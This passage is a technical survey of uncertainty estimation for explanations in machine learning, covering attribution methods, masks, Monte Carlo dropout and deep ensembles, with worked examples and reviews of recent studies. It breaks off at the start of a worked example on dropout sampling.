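# Uncertainty estimates for explanations: Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles applied to attributions and masks

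## What are attributions, masks and predictive uncertainty?

Uncertainty estimation for explanations is part of explainable AI, the field that builds tools for understanding how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. One common tool is the attribution method, which scores every feature of an input (every pixel, word or laboratory value) for its contribution to one output of the model. If a neural network classifies a scan as cancerous, a doctor can use the scores to check whether the result was based on the tumour or on a label in the corner of the picture.

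However, the same network retrained from a different random start may well give the same diagnosis with different scores. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to measure this variation, mostly with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, two techniques that others had developed for predictions. Understanding this work requires knowing what an explanation is and how researchers measure a neural network's uncertainty.

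### Attribution maps

A linear model shows the idea with almost no machinery. Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat, in euros, as

$$\text{rent} = 200 + 10 \times (\text{area in m}^2) - 50 \times (\text{km to the nearest station}).$$

For a flat of 60 m² that lies 2 km from a station, the prediction is 700. The area contributes 10 × 60 = 600, the distance contributes −50 × 2 = −100, and the constant 200 belongs to neither. The pair (600, −100) is an attribution map, which gives each feature a signed score for one output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who work with linear models routinely inspect such products of coefficient and feature value when they debug a prediction.

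Even here, the attributions depend on which input we compare the flat with, called the *baseline*. The map (600, −100) uses a baseline flat with no area, right at the station. We could instead use a typical flat, say 50 m² at 1 km, for which the model predicts 650. The area then gets 10 × (60 − 50) = 100 and the distance gets −50, which add up to the 50 euros between the two predictions. Both maps are correct for the baselines they use.

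A deep network has no fixed coefficients, and the nearest substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. *Gradient times input* multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so feature $i$ gets the score $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. On a linear model, this score is the coefficient times the feature value. On a nonlinear function, the score can be badly wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-feature function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets a score of zero, although it accounts for the entire output.

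Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Write $z(s) = (1-s)\,x' + s\,x$ for the point a fraction $s$ of the way along that line. Feature $i$ then gets its distance from the baseline times its average gradient:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(z(s)\bigr)\, ds, \qquad \text{where } \partial_i f \text{ is the gradient for feature } i.$$

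In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature gets the correct score of 1. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with roughly 20 to 300 steps. The scores still depend heavily on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, shows this with the product $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature a score of ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all the credit to the second feature, because only that feature changes along the path.

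*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, distributes the network's output backward through the layers to the input. It divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, and keeps the total the same in every layer. Variants of the method use different rules for dividing the shares. In a network of ReLU units (which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative values into zero) with no constant terms, one common variant gives the same scores as gradient times input.

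*Guided backpropagation*, from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), changes how the gradient is computed. On the ordinary backward pass, a ReLU unit blocks the signal if its input was negative on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal from the layer above, which removes the influence of units that lower the activation under study. The resulting pictures are sharper, but they are no longer true gradients, and they look much the same after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

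The last method, *LIME*, doesn't need access to the network's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random subsets of the patches, and run the model on each altered copy. They then fit a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and allowing only a few non-zero coefficients. These coefficients are the attribution scores. The linear model only has to match the network near this one image, but it may match it poorly if the network is strongly non-linear even there.

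### Masks

A mask marks features as in or out. Formally it is a vector $m$ with one entry per feature, each either 0 or 1 or somewhere in between, and it acts on the input like this:

$$x_{\text{masked}} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot x',$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Where $m_i = 1$ the feature stays; where $m_i = 0$ a baseline value such as grey or blur takes its place.

A mask can be found by searching for it, and Fong and Vedaldi describe two versions of this search in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). The "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes a class's score drop sharply. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is removed. Both need a setting that balances the region's size against the score, and the resulting mask depends on that setting. *Understanding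 Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this trade-off by fixing the mask's area in advance and finding the mask of that area that maximises the model's output.

An attribution map gives each feature its own share of the output, and that share can be negative. A mask describes a set of features taken together, and its entries are never negative and do not add up to the output. Suppose a photograph contains two equally recognisable cats. An attribution map may divide the credit between them. The smallest preserving mask will cover only one cat, since one is enough for the label "cat", and which one it covers may be close to random. The smallest deleting mask has to cover both. A search for masks can therefore have several equally good answers that barely overlap, so two masks for the same image can disagree even when both are equally good.

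You can also turn an attribution map into a mask by keeping, say, the top tenth of the scores and discarding their sizes.

### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what the model actually uses to reach its output. For the rent formula anyone can check this by reading the formula. For a deep network nobody has the right answer to compare with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input and watching the output. The two standard tests come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. The *deletion test* runs as follows:

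1. Rank all pixels by their attributed importance.
2. Remove the top-ranked pixels from the image, by setting them to a constant value, and record the probability that the model now gives to the class.
3. Remove the next batch, record again, and carry on until nothing is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A low area is good because, if the map has found the pixels that matter, the probability should drop sharply as soon as they are removed. The *insertion test*, by contrast, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores pixels, most important first. Here a high area is good, because the probability should rise sharply early on.

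In an invented example of the deletion score, an image has four patches and an initial class probability of 0.9. Removing the patches in one map's order gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area under that curve is about 0.28. The reverse order gives 0.85, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, with an area of about 0.69. Lower is better, so the first map scores clearly better, even though both curves start and end at the same values.

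The tests have a weakness in how they remove pixels. A half-deleted photograph is unlike anything the network saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned a year earlier, about a similar test, that the score may drop because the picture looks strange, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. Petsiuk and colleagues found a related problem with insertion. When an oval region is restored on a plain canvas, the classifier may report a balloon, so they start the insertion test from a blurred image. They avoid blur for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. These choices are sensible, but an insertion or deletion score means little unless the reader knows which ones were made.

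Faithfulness is easy to confuse with *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), and an explanation can have either without the other. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognises the car partly by the road, a faithful map highlights the road, but any test that compares the map with a human-drawn box around the car will score it lower for that. An unfaithful map that highlights only the car is more worrying, because it looks right and gives nobody a reason to check it.

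*Stability* measures how little an explanation changes when someone retrains the network, repeats a random step or slightly changes the input. It can be computed without knowing what the network relies on. Instability is sometimes a defect of the explanation. Raw gradients, for example, often vary more than the function they come from. But Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, note that when a model's output changes quickly from one input to the next, a faithful explanation may have to change quickly too, in which case smoothing it would make it more stable but less faithful.

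### Predictive uncertainty

*Predictive uncertainty* is uncertainty about the network's output, and researchers usually divide it into two kinds. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025) gives the standard definitions. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, because the training data are finite and many different settings of the network's weights would fit them about equally well. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. For example, two flats with the same area and distance from a station can still rent for different amounts. More data of the same kind reduces only the epistemic part.

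An ordinary trained network always returns the same output for a given input, so a single run cannot show how much other plausible networks would disagree. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both address this by producing many networks instead of one.

Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a training trick from 2012. During training, dropout switches off each unit in a layer at random with some probability $p$. As Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019) write it in their *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, the output of a layer becomes

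$$y = f(Wx) \circ m, \qquad m_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-p),$$

where $W$ holds the weights, $f$ here stands for the layer's activation function, and each $m_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. (This $m$ acts on units inside the network and has nothing to do with the masks that serve as explanations.) The purpose is to stop the network from memorising its training data. At test time the usual practice is to switch dropout off, keep every unit, and multiply the layer's outputs by $1-p$ to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani, in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), proposed leaving it on. Each run then uses a different random sub-network, and they argued that the collection of runs approximates what a Bayesian model would do, namely average over all the weight settings that the data leave plausible.

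A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network makes its own prediction. The method requires one training run per network, whereas Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network trained with dropout.

From there the arithmetic is the same for both. Write $f_t(x)$ for the output of the $t$-th sampled or separately trained network, out of $T$. The prediction is the mean and the uncertainty is the variance around it, or its square root, the standard deviation:

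$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(f_t(x) - \mu(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose five runs give an image "cat" probabilities of 0.90, 0.86, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. The mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is about 0.03. Another image gets 0.99, 0.55, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.91. Its mean is still fairly high at 0.80, but the standard deviation is about 0.19, and a single run could have given 0.99.

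This variance mostly captures the epistemic part. If all five runs had returned exactly 0.5, the variance would be zero, but the prediction would still be a toss-up. For predictions of a quantity such as rent, Gal and Ghahramani therefore add a separate term for the noise in the data. The variance is also an imperfect measure of the epistemic part. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that the spread depends on the chosen dropout probability, and that the approximation can fail far from the training data. A warning would be most useful for those unfamiliar inputs.

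### What can make an explanation uncertain

Applying an attribution method to each of the $T$ networks gives $T$ maps of the same input, called the *explanation distribution*. The same two formulas then apply to each feature separately. The resulting uncertainty need not resemble the predictive uncertainty, because differences between the networks in individual scores can cancel when the scores add up to the output.

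Chiaburu and colleagues write an explanation as a function $e_\theta(x, f)$ of the input $x$, the network $f$ with its weights, and the explainer's settings $\theta$. Any of these three can vary while the other two stay fixed.

The *input* varies because measurements are noisy. A second scan of the same patient a minute later will differ slightly in every pixel, and these small differences may lead to larger ones in the map.

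The *network* varies because training involves chance and the data do not uniquely determine the weights. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both address this source of uncertainty. Chiaburu and colleagues liken it to epistemic uncertainty, and input noise to aleatoric uncertainty. The analogy is loose in their experiments, where they add random noise only to the final layer's weights, a much narrower change than training a new network.

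The *explainer* is also a source of variation, even when the image and network are fixed. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs can return different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. When Chiaburu and colleagues reduced the noise they added to the input, the sampling kept the variation in LIME's scores from falling below a certain level. Integrated gradients involves no random draws in its basic form, but it needs a baseline, and the $x_1 x_2$ example shows how much its scores can depend on the choice of baseline.

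An uncertainty estimate covers only the factors that were varied to compute it. For example, ten ensemble members may produce very similar integrated-gradients maps with a black baseline, then switch to a quite different map, again very similar across members, with a blurred baseline. The spread across members would be small in both cases and would not measure how much the map depends on the baseline.

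Uncertainty *in an explanation* is how much the map or mask varies, while an explanation *of uncertainty* is an ordinary attribution map whose target is the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) distinguishes the two. Suppose an ensemble gives a chest X-ray a 60% probability of pneumonia, but its members disagree widely. An explanation of that uncertainty might highlight a blurred patch at the base of the left lung as the reason for the disagreement. The uncertainty in the explanation depends on whether the members' separate maps of the evidence for pneumonia highlight the same part of the lung.

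## Why does a confident prediction not imply a reliable explanation?

The members of an ensemble may all detect pneumonia in an X-ray but rely on different parts of the lung, because networks can reach the same output from different features. They can also disagree about the output while giving the features the same relative importance. Some short algebra shows how both can happen.

### Predictive variance as a sum of covariances

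Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, connect predictive uncertainty to the variation among attribution maps. Take $T$ sampled or separately trained networks. Write $a_{ti}$ for the score that network $t$'s map gives to feature $i$, and $\bar a_i$ for the average of that score over the networks. The covariance of the scores for features $i$ and $j$ is

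$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(a_{ti}-\bar a_i)(a_{tj}-\bar a_j).$$

When $i = j$, this covariance is the variance of a single feature's attribution, the usual measure of explanation uncertainty. When $i$ and $j$ differ, it is positive if networks that give feature $i$ an unusually high score also tend to give feature $j$ an unusually high score, and negative if they tend to give $j$ an unusually low one.

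Now suppose that each network's scores add up to its output, so that $\sum_i a_{ti} = f_t(x)$. The average scores then add up to the average output $\mu(x)$, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$f_t(x) - \mu(x) = \sum_i (a_{ti} - \bar a_i).$$

Squaring the right-hand side produces every possible product of two deviations. Averaging over the networks turns each product into a covariance, while the left-hand side becomes the predictive variance:

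$$\sigma^2(x) = \sum_i\sum_j C_{ij} = \sum_i C_{ii} + \sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}.$$

Predictive variance is therefore the sum of all the entries in the covariance matrix, while the per-feature variances are only the diagonal entries. For a 224 × 224 image, the diagonal has about 50,000 entries and the whole matrix about 2.5 billion. The off-diagonal entries can be negative and can cancel the diagonal completely, so the predictive variance can be zero even when the per-feature variances are not.

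The identity holds for layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input in a ReLU network without constant terms, because their scores add up to the output. For integrated gradients, completeness makes the matrix's entries add up to the variance of $f(x) - f(x')$, which equals the predictive variance if all the networks give the same output for the baseline. The scores from LIME and guided backpropagation need not add up to the output, so these methods lack even this link between the two uncertainties.

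### Agreement for different reasons

Two features are enough to show the cancellation. Let the input be (1, 1) and let each network compute $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Half the networks have the weights (1, 0) and the other half have (0, 1). Every network predicts 1, so the predictive variance is 0. But half the attribution maps are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). Each feature's average score is ½, and every network is ½ away from it, so each variance is 0.25. Whenever one score is above its average, the other is below by the same amount, so the covariance is −0.25:

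$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0.25 + 0.25 - 0.25 - 0.25 = 0.$$

The gap widens with more features. If $d$ features are interchangeable and each network relies on just one, with the same number of networks for each, the attribution variances on the diagonal sum to $1 - 1/d$ while the predictive variance stays at 0.

This can happen in real data when several features carry the same information. Suppose that larger flats always have proportionally more rooms, and that we rescale area and number of rooms so that the two are equal for every flat in the training data. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the rents equally well, and which ones a network learns depends on chance. The disagreement would show on an unusual flat such as (1, 0), where half the networks predict 1 and half predict 0, but not in the predictions for ordinary flats. *The Impact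 of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term *decision-basis multiplicity* for models of similar accuracy that reach the same decision from different features. Researchers look for it by retraining.

Each map in the example is faithful to its own network, since a network with the weights (1, 0) ignores the second feature, so the spread between maps isn't an error of the attribution method. The spread matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn what determines rents, because another training run could have given the opposite answer, but it matters less to an engineer debugging the one network in use. If the system in use averages the whole ensemble, it computes ½$x_1$ + ½$x_2$, and the average map (½, ½) is faithful to that function even though no single member computes it.

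### Disagreement with the same map

In the converse case, the input is still (1, 1), but half the networks have weights (0.25, 0.25) and the other half have (0.75, 0.75). They predict 0.5 and 1.5, so the predictive variance is 0.25. The raw scores also vary, because they add up to an output that varies. Each has a variance of 0.0625, and their covariance is +0.0625 because they rise and fall together. The four entries of the covariance matrix again add up to the predictive variance.

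But people often care more about a feature's share of the output than its raw score. Dividing each map by its total gives (0.5, 0.5) for every network, so the features' relative importance is the same across networks even though the size of the output differs. This difference counts as explanation uncertainty if we compute the variance before rescaling the maps, but not if we compute it afterward.

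Purely aleatoric uncertainty need not affect the maps. Suppose the label is a fair coin toss, and every network gives it a probability of 0.5 using the same weights, (0.25, 0.25). The outcome is as uncertain as it can be, but all the maps are identical, even before rescaling.

Entropy separates this case from real disagreement between networks. For a yes-or-no outcome, the entropy $H(p)$ is 0 bits if the probability is 0 or 1, and 1 bit if it is 0.5. One of the methods that Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use splits the total uncertainty as follows:

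$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic},$$

where $p_t$ is network $t$'s probability and $\bar p$ is the average. For the coin, the total and the aleatoric part are both 1 bit, which leaves 0 for the epistemic part. If half the networks instead gave a probability of 0 and half gave 1, the average would still be 0.5 and the total still 1 bit, but now all of it would be epistemic. A user who sees only the average probability can't tell the two cases apart, although the networks' attributions must differ in the second if they add up to the output.

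### Two readings of the diagonal

Researchers have interpreted the diagonal of the covariance matrix in both senses that Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro distinguish. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, treat the variance of a feature's attribution as uncertainty *in the explanation*. Bley and colleagues treat the same kind of number as part of an explanation *of the uncertainty*, namely how much the feature contributes to the networks' disagreement about the output.

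Chau and colleagues show that the uncertainty of an explanation differs from an explanation of the prediction's uncertainty. They use Shapley values, an attribution rule from game theory that scores each feature by how much the output changes when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. (SHAP methods compute or estimate these values.) Their models are Gaussian processes, which give a probability distribution over functions, so each Shapley value has a distribution too. The average of these Shapley values equals the Shapley values of the average prediction, but their variance generally differs from the Shapley values of the prediction's variance.

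In the example with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), each attribution has a variance of 0.25, but each feature's share of the predictive variance is 0. With both features set to 0, all the networks agree. Adding the first feature raises the variance from 0 to 0.25, because half the networks now predict 1 and half predict 0. Adding the second brings it back to 0. Each feature therefore gets +0.25 in one order and −0.25 in the other, which averages to 0, as expected when there is no predictive uncertainty to explain. Chau and colleagues conclude that methods which divide a model's variance among the features cannot measure the uncertainty of an explanation.

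Bley and colleagues reduce their matrix to one score per feature in two ways. "Diag" keeps only the diagonal, while "marg" sums each row, so that a feature's score also includes its share of the interactions. In the example, diag gives (0.25, 0.25) and marg gives (0, 0). By definition, diag correctly measures how much the attributions vary, but it doesn't account for the predictive variance here, because its scores sum to 0.5 and the predictive variance is 0.

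The two readings coincide when the off-diagonal entries in each row add up to zero, most simply because the scores vary independently. For example, if the two weights are independently 0 or 1 with equal chance, the prediction is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The variance of the prediction is then 0.5, and each feature contributes its own variance of 0.25. Features that carry overlapping information, as neighbouring pixels usually do, are unlikely to behave this way.

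Bley and colleagues tested their scores as explanations of uncertainty. They trained deep ensembles of ten networks on each of seven tabular datasets, with tasks such as predicting house or electricity prices. They ran a deletion test that tracked the predictive variance instead of the class probability, so a lower area under the curve still means a better explanation. Diag scores from layer-wise relevance propagation had the lowest average area, 0.269, compared with 0.284 for marg scores, 0.288 for relevance propagation applied directly to the variance, and 0.333 for integrated gradients. Diag also came first with Monte Carlo dropout, at 0.354 compared with 0.382 for marg.

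Diag wins although it ignores part of the variance. Bley and colleagues suggest that this is because interactions are hard to assign to single features and lose their meaning as the test removes more of the input. The choice of examples may also have helped diag, because the test used the 100 inputs with the highest predictive variance in each dataset, which would exclude inputs where the covariances cancel the diagonal. The test measures how faithful the scores are to the model's uncertainty, so it does not show whether the maps of the *prediction* are faithful.

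In a second experiment, they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained five networks to classify faces as male or female using only pictures of people without glasses, then tested the ensemble on people who wore them. The diag scores highlighted the glasses as a main source of uncertainty, but much less so after further training on the missing pictures of people with glasses. They picked the 100 images whose uncertainty fell the most after that training, so the experiment shows the method on favourable cases.

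The interactions that diag leaves out can also be informative. In forecasts of German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020, high renewable production and low demand around midnight jointly increased the uncertainty. From this, Bley and colleagues identified the gap between demand and renewable supply as a main driver of the uncertainty.

Other methods attribute uncertainty without a covariance matrix. For example, *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) divides up the entropy of a model's output. Schiller (2026) points out in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* that researchers have judged such methods by inconsistent metrics.

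### Predictive uncertainty as a warning sign

Predictive uncertainty guarantees nothing about the explanation, but it could still be a useful warning if it usually rises with the explanation's uncertainty. It also takes far less computation to estimate. Fifty runs with dropout give an estimate of predictive uncertainty, while computing a LIME explanation for each of the fifty sub-networks, with 5,000 altered inputs per explanation, takes 250,000 runs.

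#### Similar maps and similar predictions

Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, compared attribution maps within ordinary deep ensembles on four image datasets. They used GradCAM, which produces a coarse map of the image regions that raise a class's score. When the members' maps were more similar, more members usually agreed with the ensemble's overall prediction. This is evidence about how stable the maps are across training runs, and it supports using disagreement between predictions as a warning that the maps may differ too.

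They then trained new ensembles with a penalty for similar maps. The maps became less alike, but the predictions hardly did. One of their measures compares the errors on which members differ with the errors they share. It rose from 0.22 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and stayed at 0.86 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. A rival method that acts directly on the predictions raised it to 0.32 and 1.78, so the measure can detect a change. The individual networks were also about as accurate as before. Much as in the two-feature example, the explanations became more varied without a clear matching change in the predictions. However, nobody tested whether the maps were faithful, so the penalty may have changed the GradCAM maps more than it changed what the networks relied on.

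#### Uncertainty gating

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make the most detailed case for using predictive uncertainty as a warning. They propose computing the epistemic uncertainty of a prediction before explaining it. If it exceeds a threshold, the system either skips the explanation or switches to a more thorough method. With dropout and LIME, checking every prediction and explaining only the more certain half takes 51% as much computation as explaining them all.

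Most of their experiments test stability. They added noise to an input and compared the feature rankings before and after using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Across four tabular datasets, five types of model and several attribution methods, average uncertainty mostly rose and average stability fell as the noise increased. On photographs of tomato leaves, where they used a different similarity measure, the rank correlation between average uncertainty and average stability across seven noise levels was −1.0. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because noise raises average uncertainty and lowers average stability, so the two would correlate even if uncertainty did not differ between stable and unstable explanations at the same noise level.

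A better test compares individual inputs. For three of the datasets, Mikriukov and colleagues sorted the test samples by a random forest's uncertainty before adding any noise. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the variance across trees serves as its uncertainty. They drew 50 samples from each third and computed SHAP explanations. Rankings were most stable for the low-uncertainty samples, less stable for the middle third, and much less stable for the high-uncertainty samples. The order was the same on every dataset and at every noise level.

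They also tested a threshold on uncertainty. They pooled 500 samples at ten noise levels, called an explanation stable if τ was at least 0.7, and kept the half with the lowest uncertainty. Of the explanations they kept, 99.6% were stable for a dataset of bean varieties, 100% for rice varieties and 73.5% for wine quality. Their figures imply that about 81%, 88% and 64% were stable before filtering, so the threshold helped on all three datasets, but it also discarded about four in ten of the stable explanations. Wine was the hardest case because uncertainty varied little between wines. Its standard deviation was half its mean, compared with about one and a half times the mean for beans and rice.

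The benefit was smaller for a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout, the combination closest to this report's subject. The table gives the average τ when the system explains every prediction and when it explains only the more certain half.

| Dataset | Random forest and SHAP, all | Random forest and SHAP, half | Dropout network and LIME, all | Dropout network and LIME, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
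| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Beans | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

For wine, the dropout network's more certain half had slightly *less* stable explanations than the full set.

Two further experiments, with 50 samples in each group, test faithfulness. In one, Mikriukov and colleagues replaced the one to five features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values and measured how far the prediction moved. It moved much further for low-uncertainty samples, which they take as evidence that those explanations are more faithful. But the difference could also come from measuring the change in log-odds, a scale that stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1. When the trees of a forest agree, its probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so these predictions had more room to move. Replacing random features in the same samples would show how much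 of the difference comes from the ranking.

In the other experiment, they added columns of random noise to the data and retrained the models. SHAP attributed more of the prediction to the noise columns when predictive uncertainty was high. This shows that explanations of uncertain predictions point to irrelevant features more often. These explanations may still be faithful, because an overfitted model may use the noise, and a faithful explanation would then have to include it.

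The gate may also look better with a random forest than it would with other models. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added small amounts of noise to data on customer churn, credit risk and employee turnover, then compared the stability of the predictions with the stability of their SHAP explanations. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 for random forests, but only 0.44, 0.38 and 0.33 for XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM, three models that add up many small trees. For those three, many inputs kept a stable prediction while their explanation changed. These results suggest that a gate tuned on one type of model may not work as well on another, although the paper measured prediction stability rather than epistemic uncertainty.

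#### Choosing an explanation by the type of uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues use the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide what to show the user. If epistemic uncertainty is high, they reject the explanation and report that the model lacks training data for this input. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, they give a counterfactual, a similar case with a different outcome. If both are low, they show SHAP scores.

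The experiments on choosing between SHAP and counterfactuals used ten small tabular datasets and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the seven most similar training examples. Instability here means how much the SHAP scores changed relative to a small change in the input. When aleatoric uncertainty was estimated from the neighbours' labels, its rank correlation with this instability ranged from −0.31 to 0.68. Removing the 30% of samples with the highest epistemic uncertainty narrowed that range to −0.05 to 0.68. When aleatoric uncertainty was estimated with a random forest instead, the same step lowered the correlation on five of the ten datasets, in one case from 0.56 to 0.17.

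These results are consistent with the coin-toss example, where noisy data left the maps unchanged, because that example compares networks on the same input, while Zhu and colleagues move the input and keep the model fixed. Where two classes mix, a small step can change which neighbours vote, and therefore the explanation.

When aleatoric uncertainty was estimated from neighbours, higher uncertainty went with a shorter distance to the counterfactual on all ten datasets, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.89. Much of this follows from the definitions, because the estimate is high when nearby examples have different labels, and the counterfactual is the nearest example with a different label. With the random-forest estimate, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30.

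The evidence for rejecting explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high consists of examples. The most uncertain sample in a dataset on types of glass lay far from the training data on the two features with the highest SHAP scores. For the most uncertain image in a set of handwritten digits, the counterfactual made no sense to a reader. These are good reasons not to show such explanations to users, but they don't establish whether the explanations are faithful, because an explanation can accurately describe how a model handles an input it should not have been given.

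#### Confidence from a single prediction

Many systems report only a label and a probability, which are less informative than an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) reports that explanations for BERT, a language model that companies use to classify text, flipped at a rate of 0.475 after small changes to the text. When the predicted label stayed the same, the rate was still 0.471. Users could therefore infer almost nothing from an unchanged label about whether the explanation had changed, although the probability may have changed.

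Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared the stability of explanations across predicted probabilities. They ran SHAP five times on the same trained model and input, each time with a different random sample of background data. For one loan that a model confidently refused, one run gave the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length as the top three reasons, while another gave savings, checking account and credit history. Across four datasets, explanations were generally more stable for predictions above 0.9 or below 0.1 than for those between 0.4 and 0.6. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, several types of model showed the reverse. Hwang and colleagues suggest that confident predictions can have several features with small and nearly equal scores, so a slight change in the scores can reorder them.

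## How does dropout sampling produce a spread of attributions?

Predictive uncertainty is only a rough guide to how reliable an explanation is, so the direct way to learn how much an attribution map varies is to compute it many times. This takes fairly little compute with Monte Carlo dropout because all the sub-networks it samples come from a single trained network.

### The sampling procedure

The procedure starts from a network trained with dropout:

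1. Leave dropout switched on, and put every other layer in its test setting.
2. Choose at random which units to drop. The remaining units form a sub-network.
3. Run the input forward through this sub-network and record the output.
4. Compute the attribution map in the same sub-network. Gradient methods need one backward pass for this.
5. Store the map and return to step 2, until there are $T$ maps.
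6. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each feature's score.

It is worth keeping the individual maps, since some other summaries, such as percentiles, cannot be computed from the mean and standard deviation.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong because many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations. In their training setting, these layers use the statistics of the inputs processed together, so the spread also depends on the other images in the batch. *DWFAU-Net*, which outlines coronary arteries in CT scans, left these layers in their training setting during its 20 dropout passes, so its uncertainty estimates don't come from dropout alone.

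Step 4 requires the same units to stay dropped while each map is computed. Integrated gradients, for example, needs the same sub-network at every point between the baseline and the input, or its scores will not add up to the change in any one sub-network's output. With LIME, if different units were dropped for each of the 5,000 altered copies, the linear fit would average out most of the dropout noise, and the spread would look much too small.

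We also have to decide which output to explain. Suppose seven of ten sub-networks classify an image as a cat and three as a dog. If each map explains its own sub-network's top class, the set mixes evidence for cats with evidence for dogs, and part of the spread comes from the change of class. It is better to average the class probabilities over all ten sub-networks, pick the class with the highest average, and explain that class's score in every sub-network. If that class is "cat", the maps from the three "dog" sub-networks also show evidence for "cat", however weak.

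For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the average of the $T$ maps equals the map of the average score, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The mean map is therefore a valid explanation of the averaged model. This equality does not hold in general for guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass.

Two variants change what is random and leave the other steps the same. *DropConnect* drops individual weights instead of whole units, which Labach and colleagues note requires larger random masks. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million random choices rather than a thousand. With *Flipout*, the network learns a mean and a spread for every weight, and each run draws weights from around those means instead of dropping any. Random sign flips give every input in a batch a different draw with little extra computation.

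### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$f = h_1 + h_2, \qquad h_1 = \text{relu}(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2).$$

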